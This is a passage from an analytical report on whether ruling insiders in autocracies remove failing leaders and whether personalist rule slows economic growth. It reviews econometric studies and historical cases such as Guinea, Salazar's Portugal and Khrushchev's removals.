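Prosperity might also make a ruling group confident enough to rotate its leaders. A secure party could let leaders retire on schedule in good times even if it had never dismissed one for failure. Growth seems unlikely to unseat rulers directly, since Treisman (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, found that faster growth improves a leader's chances of survival in the short run.

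The count records that a leader left but not why, so it doesn't distinguish among these possibilities. South Korea had four leaders between 1973 and 1981, one of the fastest rates of turnover among the autocracies on the growth list. One of the three changes followed an assassination, and another came after a general had seized control of the army. Neither looks like a selectorate dismissing a leader for bad policy.

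### What does a ruler's death reveal?

The theory depends on the continuity probability, which is the chance that the ruling group supplies the successor when an autocrat loses power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, describe this as one of three possible outcomes. In the other two, voters elect a new government or a different group sets up its own autocracy.

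It is hard to estimate a ruling group's chance of keeping power after a change of leader, because insiders choose when ordinary changes happen. A group that expected to lose power would leave its ruler in place, so removals come mostly from groups that felt safe. Besley and Kudamatsu therefore treat a leader's natural death as a natural experiment, since it happens whether or not the insiders are ready. If their theory is right, the ruling group should survive the death of a leader who governed well and should often lose power after the death of one who governed badly.

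Guinea is their example of a group that lost power. Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled from independence in 1958 until he died on 26 March 1984. Under him, income per head shrank by 0.7% a year, and life expectancy was almost 15 years lower than in other countries with the same income. The political bureau of his Democratic Party of Guinea, the only legal party, had 45 days to choose a successor and was hours from doing so when army officers seized power on 3 April. Their leader, Colonel Lansana Conté, became president and dissolved the party. Besley and Kudamatsu conclude that the bureau had held power only through Touré, so its members could not have risked removing him.

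Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares Guinea with Tanzania, which also had a single party, a legislature and regular elections. Tanzania's constitution made the vice-president the successor, and its presidents kept the same people in senior posts long enough for them to build their own support. In Guinea, Touré reshuffled his defence ministers often and left the post empty for long periods, so nobody stood out as the next leader. On this account, a ruler can lower the continuity probability by making sure no colleague could replace him. Tanzania's ruling party has survived every change of president since 1985, yet the country is on none of Besley and Kudamatsu's lists of successes, so a ruling group secure enough to remove a bad leader may still tolerate one.

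Besley and Kudamatsu contrast Guinea with Portugal, which António de Oliveira Salazar had governed as prime minister since 1932. In September 1968 a stroke put him in a coma. The president, a retired admiral named Américo Thomaz, consulted the regime's leading figures and ten days later appointed Marcello Caetano, who governed until 1974. They identify the armed forces as the selectorate because the army had held power before Salazar and the president, always a military man, could legally dismiss the prime minister. They infer that the threat of dismissal may have kept Salazar's policies sound.

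Senior officers had tried to use that power seven years before the stroke. The defence minister, Júlio Botelho Moniz, and other reformers had spent years asking Salazar for money to prepare the army for colonial war (Rodrigues 2013, *Militares e Política*). After the revolt in Angola in early 1961, they asked Thomaz to dismiss Salazar. Thomaz refused and warned Salazar, who dismissed the plotters on 13 April, hours before they were to meet and agree on a coup. The dismissals broke the chain of command, so the conspirators could no longer count on their troops (Filatov 2023, *Military against Salazar*). Salazar then gave the top commands to loyal officers.

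The officers objected to a failing policy, as the theory predicts, but their attempt shows how weak the check on Salazar was. According to Rodrigues, they gave up partly because they feared the armed forces would fight one another. Besley and Kudamatsu's model leaves out that fear because it assumes that insiders can act together. The economy grew by about 5% a year under Salazar and 7% under Caetano, so growth did not depend on a credible threat from the army.

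Thailand's succession was as smooth as Portugal's. Field Marshal Sarit Thanarat, who had taken power in a coup in 1958, died in December 1963, and King Bhumibol appointed another officer, Thanom Kittikachorn, to replace him. Besley and Kudamatsu treat the king and the military as the selectorate. Their best evidence that it could discipline a ruler comes from 1973, when the army refused to put down student protests and Thanom fled the country. But the regime they count as successful had ended five years earlier, and the protests came from outside the elite.

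Besley and Kudamatsu list 30 regimes in which a ruler died of natural causes but discuss only a few, of which Guinea is the only failure. Thirteen of the 30 scored zero on every measure of success, and in ten of those the political system kept the same Polity coding for at least five more years. They include Egypt after Gamal Abdel Nasser, Algeria after Houari Boumédiène and Iran after Ruhollah Khomeini. The coding describes how a country is governed, not which group governs it, so it may miss some transfers of power. Even so, Guinea was unusual among badly governed autocracies.

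A larger set of deaths supports the same conclusion. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), by the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases. Highly personalised regimes collapsed in 22% of cases and institutionalised ones in 6%.

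The difference is in the direction that Besley and Kudamatsu would predict, but it makes a collapse much more informative than a survival. If an observer initially thinks a regime is equally likely to be personalised or institutionalised, a collapse after the ruler's death should raise the probability that it was personalised to about 79%, while survival should lower it only to 45%. Guinea's collapse is therefore reasonable evidence of a weak ruling group, but the orderly successions in Portugal and Thailand are weak evidence either way, since most dictatorships of any kind would have managed the same.

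A regime may also survive its leader's death more easily than his dismissal. Good Authority reports that only 43% of regimes were intact a year after a ruler left by other means, such as a coup, a revolt or a term limit. Some of the gap arises because regimes already in trouble have more coups and revolts. But insiders who have just lost a leader they supported also have good reason to unite behind a successor, whereas those who depose one may have to fight his remaining allies. Estimates based on natural deaths therefore probably overstate the continuity probability.

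### Did insiders discipline their rulers in Brazil and Romania?

Brazil's armed forces took power in 1964 and chose each president, leaving Congress to approve their only candidate. Besley and Kudamatsu interpret the succession of 1967 as the removal of a leader who had performed poorly. Under Humberto Castelo Branco, inflation had fallen only moderately and the industrial southeast was in recession. He tried and failed to stop Artur da Costa e Silva from succeeding him. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest he failed partly because officers disliked his economic policies. Costa e Silva appointed a new finance minister, Delfim Netto, and the economy grew rapidly.

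Castelo Branco had already decided to leave in 1967, however, so the officers overruled his choice of successor but did not shorten his term. They also had other reasons to prefer Costa e Silva. Country Studies describes hard-liners who wanted a complete purge of the left and criticised Castelo Branco for not going far enough. According to The Brazilian Report, he had planned to return power to civilians, but the military's radicals imposed Costa e Silva instead. The officers may therefore have been settling a dispute over how long and how harshly to rule. Castelo Branco had also inherited severe inflation, and Brown University Library's *Castelo Branco* records his austerity measures against it. Some of the growth under Costa e Silva may have been a delayed result of Castelo Branco's policies.

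The next succession is better evidence, though of a different point. The officers could evidently keep control of the state after losing a president. When a stroke disabled Costa e Silva in 1969, the constitution made the vice-president, the veteran congressman Pedro Aleixo, his successor. The officers refused to let Aleixo take office and installed General Emílio Garrastazu Médici.

Romania offers a comparison within one country, and even within one ruler's career. In the regime's early decades, the leaders of the Communist Party could choose their chief and challenge him. Two members of the Politburo openly attacked Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej in 1956, and he committed himself to industrialisation around the same time. He died in office in 1965, and the Politburo chose Nicolae Ceaușescu to succeed him. By the late 1970s, Ceaușescu had built a cult around himself, made his wife second in the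 party hierarchy and begun to groom his son as heir. Of the two Politburo members who had done most to put him in power, one had resigned and the other had died. No one was left to restrain him when his economic policies devastated the country in the 1980s.

The sequence matches the theory well, since the party stayed in power throughout but lost its ability to replace its leader. But the centrally planned industrialisation that failed had also produced the earlier growth, so personal rule may not have been the main cause of the trouble. Poland's economy also did badly in the 1980s, without a comparable personal dictatorship. The Romanian Politburo never removed a leader even in its stronger years, and Gheorghiu-Dej survived the challenge of 1956 and governed until his death.

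### Why don't Spain and South Korea fit?

Spain ties with Romania for the highest score on the core list, but Besley and Kudamatsu found nothing in Francisco Franco's regime that fitted their theory. A 1947 law let him rule for life and name his successor, so formally there was no selectorate. His supporters included the army, the Church, monarchists and the fascist Falange, and none seriously challenged him. He kept them balanced against one another, a method that other economists associate with rulers who loot their countries.

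Franco changed course when his policy failed, even though no insider was able to replace him. By the mid-1950s his attempt to make Spain self-sufficient had led to inflation, deficits and a shortage of foreign exchange, and workers and students were protesting. In 1957 he gave the economic ministries to two technocrats, Alberto Ullastres and Mariano Navarro Rubio, and later accepted their plan to abandon self-sufficiency, although it went against his beliefs.

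Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that the protests may have served the same purpose as elections, or that Franco may have been a "good" leader in the model's sense. The second explanation would fit any unconstrained ruler whose country prospered, so it doesn't support the theory. Spain also became a democracy after Franco died, which is awkward for the theory because it suggests that his supporters' hold on power had depended on him. Guinea's regime fell after Touré died too, and Besley and Kudamatsu take that as one reason why he governed so badly.

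In South Korea, Besley and Kudamatsu considered two possible selectorates. One was the official electoral college of 2,359 members, which re-elected President Park Chung Hee and which specialists on Korea seem to regard as a rubber stamp. The other was the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, whose director shot Park dead in 1979. Park had repeatedly purged earlier directors, and there is little sign that anyone in the regime could credibly threaten to depose him, so his assassination does not show that the threat of removal made him govern well.

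Park seems to have been more afraid of people outside his regime. He narrowly beat the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung in the presidential election of 1971, despite years of rapid growth, and abolished direct presidential elections the following year. Besley and Kudamatsu argue that the theory can at least explain this decision. Workers had gained little from growth because the regime held down their wages, so opposition voters would not reward good economic policy at the polls. Park's supporters might therefore have preferred an autocracy in which insiders could judge him on his results. This explanation assumes that insiders had the power to discipline Park, but Besley and Kudamatsu failed to find any who did.

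The search in South Korea also exposes a weakness in the cases that fit. Besley and Kudamatsu did not set a rule in advance for deciding who the selectorate was. They inferred it in each country from what happened when the leadership changed, and identified a politburo in one, an army in another, and an army together with a king in a third. Someone who already knows that a regime did well can usually find an influential group near the ruler and credit it with restraining him. A fairer test would name the selectorates of both successful and failed regimes before looking at their results. Guinea is the only failed regime they examine closely.

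Five members of the core list have no case study, and some of them would probably have been hard to fit to the argument. Throughout the years in question, Fidel Castro ruled Cuba, Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile and Omar Torrijos ruled Panama. Counting Franco's Spain, insiders never replaced the ruler in four of the twelve most successful autocracies. A ruler may stay because the threat of removal has kept him in line or because nobody could remove him, and the length of his rule is the same in either case.

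## Does later research show that personal rule harms growth?

Removing a failing ruler can raise growth only if growth depends on who rules, and it may not. Whoever is in charge, an autocracy can prosper because oil is expensive or a war has ended, and decline when conditions worsen. Before and after Besley and Kudamatsu's paper, researchers used data from well over a hundred countries to estimate how much rulers themselves affect growth. They have also studied whether economies grow more slowly when one person holds most of the power.

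### How much does the individual ruler matter?

Comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader is a poor way to measure a leader's effect, because growth affects when leaders leave. If a slump brings down a ruler and the economy then recovers, his successor will seem to have caused the recovery. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Besley and Kudamatsu also used such deaths, but to see who kept power rather than what happened to the economy.

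Their data cover 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, in which 105 leaders died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since an assassin may be reacting to economic conditions. After they dropped cases with too little growth data and deaths too close to an earlier one, 57 remained. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

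Growth fluctuates under any ruler, so they then compared the variance of these changes with the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce. The ratio of the two, J, should be about 1 if leaders have no effect. It came out at 1.312. The effect on yearly growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is then roughly

σ × √((J − 1) / T),

where σ is the usual yearly fluctuation in growth (about 6 percentage points in these countries) and T is the number of years on each side of the death (5). The answer is about 1.5 percentage points a year. This assumes that a successor's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

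For autocrats alone, J was 1.621 and the effect was 2.1 percentage points a year. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect, but there were too few deaths to rule out a modest one. Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong in regimes without political parties and disappeared where parties existed. It was also much stronger in regimes without a legislature. Individual rulers therefore seem to affect growth most where they face the fewest constraints.

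The timing of the deaths looks random. Earlier growth did not predict them, and Jones and Olken found nothing unusual when they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the actual deaths. Growth changed sharply after some of the deaths. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. China's grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Growth also improved in Guinea after Touré's death, but a coup removed the whole ruling party a week later, so the change can't be attributed to his death alone.

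On average, growth barely changed when a leader died. The average change was −0.1 points for all leaders and +0.4 for autocrats, too small to distinguish from the change for democrats. One would expect this if dead rulers and their successors came from the same pool, since some deaths would replace a bad ruler with a better one and others would do the reverse. Removing autocrats at random would therefore not change growth on average, but replacing a ruler one standard deviation below average with an average one would add about 2.1 points of growth a year.

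Insiders would first have to recognise the bad ruler, which seems hard given these figures. If growth fluctuates by 6 points a year for reasons unrelated to the ruler, and independently from year to year, a five-year average still has an error of about 2.7 points, more than the 2.1-point gap between the bad ruler and the average one. A selectorate that judged only by growth would often dismiss an unlucky ruler or keep a lucky one, even after five years. Real insiders can also watch how the ruler makes decisions, though they may depend on the same poor information as he does.

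Jones and Olken also found that a ruler's age and time in office made no difference to how much growth improved after the ruler's death. This counts against Gilli and Li's suggestion that dictators often get worse with time. Inflation was the policy outcome that changed most clearly after autocrats died. The evidence for changes in taxes, spending and trade policy was weak. There were no unusual changes in wars, though wars are too rare for the test to be very informative.

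Other economists doubt that rulers matter this much. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, describe two studies that used different methods. William Easterly (2011) found that the quality of leadership varies less among autocracies than among democracies, so it can't explain why autocracies' growth varies more. Easterly and Pennings (2017) concluded that leaders in general are unimportant for growth. The deaths are still the better evidence of cause and effect, because their timing doesn't depend on the economy. But there are only 57 cases, and the estimate of 2.1 points uses only the autocrats among them.

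### Do personalist autocracies grow more slowly?

Jones and Olken's results imply that unconstrained rulers make growth more variable, but do not show that such rulers lower it on average. Blattman and colleagues examined that question in a paper released in August 2025 and revised in January 2026. Between 1961 and 2010, average yearly growth was 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

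These averages may reflect differences between countries that have nothing to do with personal rule. A landlocked country with little industry might grow slowly and also be easy for one man to dominate. Blattman and colleagues therefore estimated an equation for up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010:

log of income per head = A × autocracy + P × personalist autocracy + effects of income in the last four years + country effect + year effect + error.

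"Autocracy" equals 1 in every autocracy and 0 in democracies, while "personalist autocracy" equals 1 only in personalist autocracies. The coefficient on the first variable, A, therefore compares institutionalised autocracies with democracies. The coefficient on the second, P, compares personalist autocracies with institutionalised ones, and A + P compares personalist autocracies with democracies.

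The country effect controls for lasting features such as geography, so the estimates come from countries that changed from one kind of regime to another. The year effect controls for events that hit all countries at once, such as a global recession. Because regimes often change during a slump, the estimates also control for four years of past income to avoid blaming the slump on the new regime.

They first treated all autocracies alike, using eight common definitions of autocracy. Under five of these definitions, autocracies were significantly poorer than democracies, by 0.5% to 0.8% of income in the first year after a transition. Under the other three, the difference was not significant. They then separated personalist autocracies from the rest, using six measures of personalism.

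| Measure of personalism | What it records | Income in personalist autocracies relative to institutionalised ones, first year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation | The ruler's control of offices and freedom from party and army | −0.99% or −1.10%, depending on the definition of autocracy | Yes, both times |
| Veto players | Branches of government that can block a change of policy | −0.86% | Yes |
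| Regime category | Whether the regime as a whole is personalist, at least in part | −0.64% | No |
| Latent personalism | The ruler's relations with the security forces, party and army | +0.12% | No |
| Executive constraints | Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.06% | No |
| Presidentialism | Checks on the executive by courts, legislature and other bodies | +0.23% | No |

The loss can grow after the first year, because each year's income depends partly on income in earlier years. But only three of the seven estimates show a significant loss, and two of those three use the same measure. Whenever personalist autocracies did significantly worse than institutionalised ones, they also did significantly worse than democracies. Institutionalised autocracies never differed significantly from democracies. Blattman and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes autocracy harms growth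 should attribute the harm to the personalist kind.

The claim about institutionalised autocracies is weaker than it sounds, because the estimates are imprecise. With power consolidation and the most closely matched definition of autocracy, the estimated difference in growth from democracies is +0.03%, with a margin of error from about −0.6% to +0.7%. The lower end is as large as the average growth shortfall of autocracies on the same definition. Under this coding, countries moved directly between democracy and institutionalised autocracy only 26 times, compared with 90 times between democracy and personalist autocracy. The data are consistent with institutionalised autocracies growing as fast as democracies or a little more slowly.

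### Why do the measures disagree?

The six measures of personalism correlate with one another at only 0.12 to 0.46, mostly around 0.2, while the eight definitions of autocracy correlate at 0.73 to 0.92. A correlation of 0.2 means that one measure explains about 4% of the variation in another. All six classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist for most of his rule, but they differ on China under Mao and on Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs.

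A formal check on a ruler may have little to do with insiders' power to remove him. The presidentialism measure depends heavily on courts, legislatures and auditors, so a one-party state with obedient courts could score as highly personalist even if its politburo could dismiss the leader. The veto-players measure has a similar defect because it counts branches of government. It puts three-quarters of autocratic country-years in the personalist group because they had no formal veto. Its significant result may therefore reflect the benefits of having a working legislature or court rather than the harm done by one-man rule.

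Power consolidation is closer to the subject of this report. It reflects how many posts a ruler holds, whether his family members hold office, and what kind of party supports him, and it can change during his time in power. But the measure of latent personalism is at least as relevant, because it gives more weight to control of the security forces, which often decides whether insiders can act against him. On this measure, personal rule shows no growth penalty.

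The lack of a significant result for the regime categories may be partly a statistical problem. That measure classifies regimes rather than leaders, so it misses a ruler who gradually frees himself from his party. It records only 22 changes between personalist and institutionalised autocracy, against 77 for power consolidation, which leaves little to compare once the equation has removed lasting differences between countries. With later releases of the World Bank's income data, the estimated penalty for personalist rule under this measure grows and is usually significant, though mostly only at the loosest conventional threshold. The same releases also strengthen the contrary evidence from the presidentialism measure, under which personalist autocracies do better than institutionalised ones in all seven alternative series, and significantly so in three.

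Where a penalty appears, it is fairly robust. The estimates for power consolidation changed little when Blattman and colleagues dropped planned economies, years of extreme growth or any single country. The penalty also remained when they separated the concentration of power from how autocratic a regime was. A comparison of reported growth with night-time light seen from satellites, a rough check on economic activity, gave no consistent sign that personalist rulers exaggerate their growth figures more than other autocrats. Such exaggeration would hide some of the damage.

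The direction of causation is less certain. The equation assumes that, after controlling for past income, no unmeasured shock affects both income and the type of regime. But suppose a ruler learns that foreign aid will end next year and takes more power for himself before the cut hurts the economy. Past income would not reflect the coming cut, so the equation would wrongly attribute the resulting slump to his personal rule.

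### How might personal rule slow growth?

Blattman and colleagues found that intermediate effects also depend on how personal rule is measured. When they measured it by power consolidation, private investment was about 4% lower in personalist than in institutionalised autocracies, while public investment was the same. Productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, was 1.3% lower. The chance of a riot in a given year was 9 percentage points higher, compared with a sample average of 25%.

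With the veto-players measure, private investment was no lower, but secondary enrolment was 2.7% lower, primary enrolment was 1.3% lower, and child mortality was slightly higher. The chance of civil war was nearly 3 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 4%. Productivity was again lower, though the evidence was weaker. Neither measure showed a difference in inflation crises, trade or market reforms.

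Both sets of results are plausible in theory. Investors may hold back if no party or legislature can stop a ruler from seizing their property. A ruler with few supporters may neglect schools and clinics because he can keep those supporters more cheaply with private favours. But if personal rule had one main effect on the economy, two good measures of personal rule should both show it. The measures more likely capture different features of government, each harmful in its own way.

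In UChicago Harris' *New research from Harris scholars finds that “personalist” autocracies underperform economically* (2025), Scott Gehlbach, one of the paper's three authors, suggests that the important factor is whether a government can make credible commitments. On this account, institutions help because investors can trust the government's promises, whereas in Besley and Kudamatsu's theory they help because insiders can dismiss a ruler who performs badly. The two can go together, since a party that would depose a leader for robbing its members also protects their investments. But a regime might keep its promises to investors and still keep an incompetent ruler for decades. The growth figures would then show a benefit from institutions that was unrelated to removing failing leaders.

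### Which institutions go with faster growth?

Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, compared particular institutions over a much longer period, using data from more than 180 countries beginning in 1789. He related each autocracy's institutions to its growth five years later. Like Blattman and colleagues, he allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in a given year. Single-party regimes grew about one percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, and also grew faster than monarchies.

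He also used an index of how well organised parties are, based on features such as local branches, activists, links to civil society and discipline in parliament. Moving from the bottom of the index to the top was associated with 1.8 percentage points more growth a year. That is a very large difference, but few countries would ever move that far. In a one-party state the index describes the ruling party, while elsewhere it also covers the opposition.

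This result supports the idea that parties restrain rulers, and fits Jones and Olken's finding that an autocrat's death changed growth only where there were no parties. But a strong party can't necessarily dismiss its leader. In Besley and Kudamatsu's example of Romania, the party was disciplined throughout but lost the power to replace Ceaușescu. A strong party may instead help growth by training competent officials or by giving ambitious people a reason to wait their turn.

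Knutsen found that autocracies with a legislature grew slightly faster, but those whose legislatures could question and investigate the ruler grew more slowly. The evidence for both findings was weak when he considered legislatures alone and stronger when he included the other institutions. The second finding does not fit the view that every limit on a ruler helps growth. However, earlier research found that binding legislatures did help. It used different measures and more recent data, which may explain the disagreement.

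Knutsen also tested selectorate theory's main prediction with direct estimates of the size of each regime's supporting coalition, and found no relation between size and growth. These estimates stop in 1920 and cover fewer than 70 countries, but the result agrees with Bueno de Mesquita's later finding that coalition size has no significant effect on the growth rate. Knutsen does not consider any of his results conclusive, because measurement errors, other differences between regimes or reverse causation could explain them.

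### Are there good autocrats?

If personal rule only made growth more variable, a country might accept the risk in the hope of an exceptional ruler. The World Bank paper *Leader Value Added* lists Deng Xiaoping, Pinochet, Lee Kuan Yew and Paul Kagame among the leaders whose supporters justify their rule partly by fast growth. Rizio and Skali used growth data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 to study how common such rulers are.

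Researchers tested whether growth under each of 661 autocrats was significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. Chance alone should put 2.5% of rulers, or about 17 people, in each group. In fact, 3.3% were significantly above average, which is too close to 2.5% to rule out luck, and 6.8% were significantly below. Other versions of the test rarely changed this pattern, though the share with significantly below-average growth ranged from about 5% to 16%.

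They then compared growth before and after these rulers took office. Under rulers with unusually good growth, the economy did no better in their first five or ten years than it had just before. These rulers seem to have inherited a boom, so a regime on any list of successful autocracies, including Besley and Kudamatsu's, may not have produced the growth that put it there. Under rulers with unusually bad growth, the economy did worse after they took over.

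The result for good rulers is more persuasive than the result for bad ones. Rizio and Skali classed rulers as bad because growth was low during their rule, so a fall from the years before is likely even if the rulers were only unlucky. By the same logic, growth should have risen under the rulers they classed as good for high growth, and it is more surprising that it did not. The basic test also compares each ruler with the world average rather than with his own country's record, so a competent autocrat in a country that would grow slowly under anyone could count as a bad one.

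The test also uses a broad definition of autocracy that includes many countries with competitive elections. When Rizio and Skali considered only the most autocratic regimes, nearly equal shares of rulers had unusually good growth (4.7%) and unusually bad growth (5.8%). Timoneda (2024) likewise finds that many highly personalist regimes perform well. Chile under Pinochet, which is personalist by all the measures, is on Besley and Kudamatsu's core list of successes. Personalist regimes could still grow more slowly on average, because growth varies so widely among both personalist and other autocracies. But whether a regime is personalist is a poor predictor of how its economy will do.

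### Is a powerful ruler one whom nobody can remove?

All this research uses the concentration of power, or the presence of parties and legislatures, as a proxy for whether insiders could remove a ruler who failed, which nobody has measured directly. These proxies can be wrong. Touré's Guinea had a party and a legislature, yet its party leaders could not have replaced him safely. Mugabe dominated Zimbabwe for decades, but the army eventually removed him.

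Power can also become concentrated after a failed attempt to correct a leader's error, as when Salazar purged the officers who had challenged his colonial policy in 1961. A data set might record such a purge as a move towards personal rule and the troubles that followed as its consequence, although the failing policy came first and provoked the challenge.

The research offers almost no evidence about removing leaders for poor performance. Jones and Olken deliberately excluded such removals because they needed changes of leader unrelated to performance. Besley and Kudamatsu linked turnover to success, but their count included departures of nearly every kind. Blattman and colleagues accounted for changes of leader in one of their checks and found income about 1% lower in years when the leader changed, roughly the same size as the personalist penalty. But they combined elections, retirements,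 deaths and coups, in democracies as well as autocracies, and a slump may have caused some of the changes, so the figure doesn't measure the economic harm from dismissing a failing autocrat. To estimate the harm and benefit of such dismissals, researchers would need to know why each ruler left, who forced him out and whether the same group stayed in power.

The data also end too early to cover some of the most important recent cases. The main panel ends in 2010 and the power-consolidation measure in 2008, so the estimates by Blattman and colleagues do not include China's growth under Xi Jinping, who became leader in 2012.

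## How do insiders remove a ruler, and why do they often fail?

Leaders of the Soviet Communist Party tried twice to remove Nikita Khrushchev, its First Secretary since 1953. They failed in June 1957 and succeeded in October 1964. Under the party's rules, the Central Committee, a body of well over a hundred senior officials, elected the First Secretary and the Presidium. The Presidium (the Politburo under another name) was a much smaller group that made the main decisions between Central Committee meetings.

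### The failed attempt of 1957

In June 1957, seven of the Presidium's eleven voting members turned against Khrushchev. Most held top government posts, and some, such as Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, had helped Stalin carry out mass executions that Khrushchev was now investigating. They accused him of ignoring his colleagues and making rash promises, such as one to overtake the United States in meat and milk production.

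*'She Saved Him'* (Brown, 2025) reconstructs the attempt to remove Khrushchev from the unedited record of the Central Committee meeting that followed. The plotters meant to finish in one afternoon, on Tuesday 18 June, when some of Khrushchev's allies were away. Nikolai Bulganin, the premier, had sent the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, to army training 65 kilometres from Moscow. Over lunch the plotters pressed Khrushchev to call a Presidium meeting for that afternoon, supposedly to discuss speeches for an anniversary. Six of the eight voting members present would be against him.

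Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's only ally with a vote, grew suspicious and whispered his fears to Ekaterina Furtseva, the Moscow party chief and a non-voting member of the Presidium. She told Leonid Brezhnev, another non-voting member, that they had to get Zhukov. Accounts differ on who telephoned whom, but Zhukov raced back at 120 kilometres an hour, and the meeting broke up that evening without a final decision.

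Over the next two days, Khrushchev's side played for time with long speeches, including one by Furtseva that reportedly lasted three to six hours, while military aircraft and cars from the KGB, the security police, brought his supporters on the Central Committee to Moscow. On Friday, 20 of them got into the Presidium's meeting and demanded that the whole committee decide, and the plotters gave way. Mikoyan later said that a delay of two or three hours could have changed the outcome. The Central Committee met for a week, backed Khrushchev and condemned his opponents, including Molotov, who became ambassador to Mongolia.

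Nobody took minutes from 18 to 21 June, and the people who later described those days had reasons to exaggerate their part in saving the First Secretary. But they agree that a majority of the Presidium was not enough to remove him. The plotters controlled neither the army nor the KGB, whose chairman they planned to dismiss, and the rules were unclear on whether the Presidium could remove a First Secretary without the Central Committee.

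Torigian (2022) argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* that this kind of ambiguity is normal in communist parties, and that leaders win power struggles less through popular policies than through personal prestige, damaging information about rivals and control of armed force. Zhukov had all three in 1957. He was the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War, he refused to accept the Presidium's decision, and he told the Central Committee that Molotov and Kaganovich had approved the execution of 38,679 people. Khrushchev dismissed him four months later. According to Russian Life (2020), the charge was "Bonapartist tendencies", meaning that he might use the army to take power himself.

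### The removal of 1964

Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny, another member of the Presidium, led the second attempt. They first had to learn what their colleagues thought without revealing their plan. According to Khrushchev's son Sergei, in Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, Brezhnev complained to other members about Khrushchev's intolerance and harsh words, and suggested only that the Central Committee should meet to criticise Khrushchev's way of working. Anyone who reported such a conversation would have had little evidence of a plot.

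Before confronting Khrushchev, the plotters won over the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky. On 12 October, a colleague telephoned Khrushchev, who was on holiday by the Black Sea, and said he was urgently needed in Moscow to discuss agriculture. According to Time, Khrushchev objected that the subject could wait until a meeting in November, but agreed to fly back the next day.

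When Khrushchev arrived, the Presidium's members accused him of bullying them, taking decisions alone, damaging agriculture with constant reorganisation and risking war over Cuba. This time he had no ally like Zhukov to call on, and the plotters had already prepared the Central Committee. He gave in, and on 14 October the committee accepted his resignation without a debate. *Khrushchev Voted Out by Reds Secretly*, a newspaper report from the time, cites sources who said he had been accused of incompetence. *Khrushchev in retirement* (Farquharson, 2020) reproduces an account of the official announcement, which instead gave his age and poor health as the reasons.

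Nikita Khrushchev's successors largely abandoned his reforms within a few years, according to a history of the period by Sergei Khrushchev. In November 1964 they reunited the local party committees, which he had split into industrial and agricultural branches two years earlier. In 1965 they abolished his regional economic councils and brought back the central ministries. In 1966 they dropped a rule that forced regular turnover in party posts.

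Dividing the party committees had caused confusion, so ending the division was probably a correction. But the division had also taken half their territory from many regional officials, and the turnover rule threatened their jobs. These officials filled the Central Committee, so its members had private as well as public reasons to remove Khrushchev. Other changes his successors made were not obviously improvements. They increased military aid to North Vietnam without pressing it to negotiate, according to HISTORY.com's *Nikita Khrushchev ousted as premier of Soviet Union* (2009).

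Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, disputes that Khrushchev fell because his policies had failed, since the plotters thought they were taking a great risk and he could have taken measures to stop them. He was warned of the plot some weeks before his fall but did little about it. His failures gave the insiders a motive, but a more alert ruler with the same record might have survived.

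### Criticism without removal: Lushan, 1959

In the summer of 1959, China's leaders met at Lushan to discuss the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to raise steel and grain output rapidly by organising peasants into huge communes. Food was already short in parts of the country, and Mao had already begun to lower some of the campaign's targets. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter that praised the campaign's achievements but criticised its waste, false reporting and disorder.

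Mao had the letter printed and handed round, then denounced it before the assembled leaders. He said that if the army chose to follow Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one. Colleagues who shared many of Peng's worries joined in condemning him. Mao replaced him with Lin Biao and began a campaign against "right opportunists" throughout the party. Officials who reported shortages risked the same charge, so they raised their targets again. The famine grew much worse in 1960. Estimates of the total death toll range from 20 to 45 million (Nyrup 2020, *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*).

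Peng wanted to change Mao's policy, not remove him. Like Zhukov, he was a defence minister and a war hero, but he wrote to Mao, who had the power to punish him, without first lining up allies. Mao could treat the letter as a challenge to his authority, and any retreat from the Great Leap would then have looked like a concession to Peng. Peng's attempt to correct the policy therefore made it worse. Without the letter, Mao might have continued to moderate the campaign, though nobody can know how far.

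### The coordination problem

The three episodes illustrate a problem that insiders face even if they all want the ruler gone. The first to act may be ruined if the others do not follow.

Suppose a minister gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 50 by joining one that fails, compared with staying out. If q is the chance of success, he should join only if

10q > 50(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 83%. If all the ministers think the chance is 60%, none will join, and the ruler is safe although a united group could depose him. If something convinces them that the chance is 90%, they will all join. What matters is what each one expects the rest to do, and a ruler who looks strong may therefore be strong.

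Finding out what the others think is dangerous too. Suppose a plotter needs five allies and each colleague he approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so he has about a 41% chance of being exposed. A vague complaint like Brezhnev's reduces this danger. Speed also reduces it, which explains why the plotters of 1957 tried to finish in an afternoon, but it left them no time to win over the Central Committee.

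### How often do insiders succeed?

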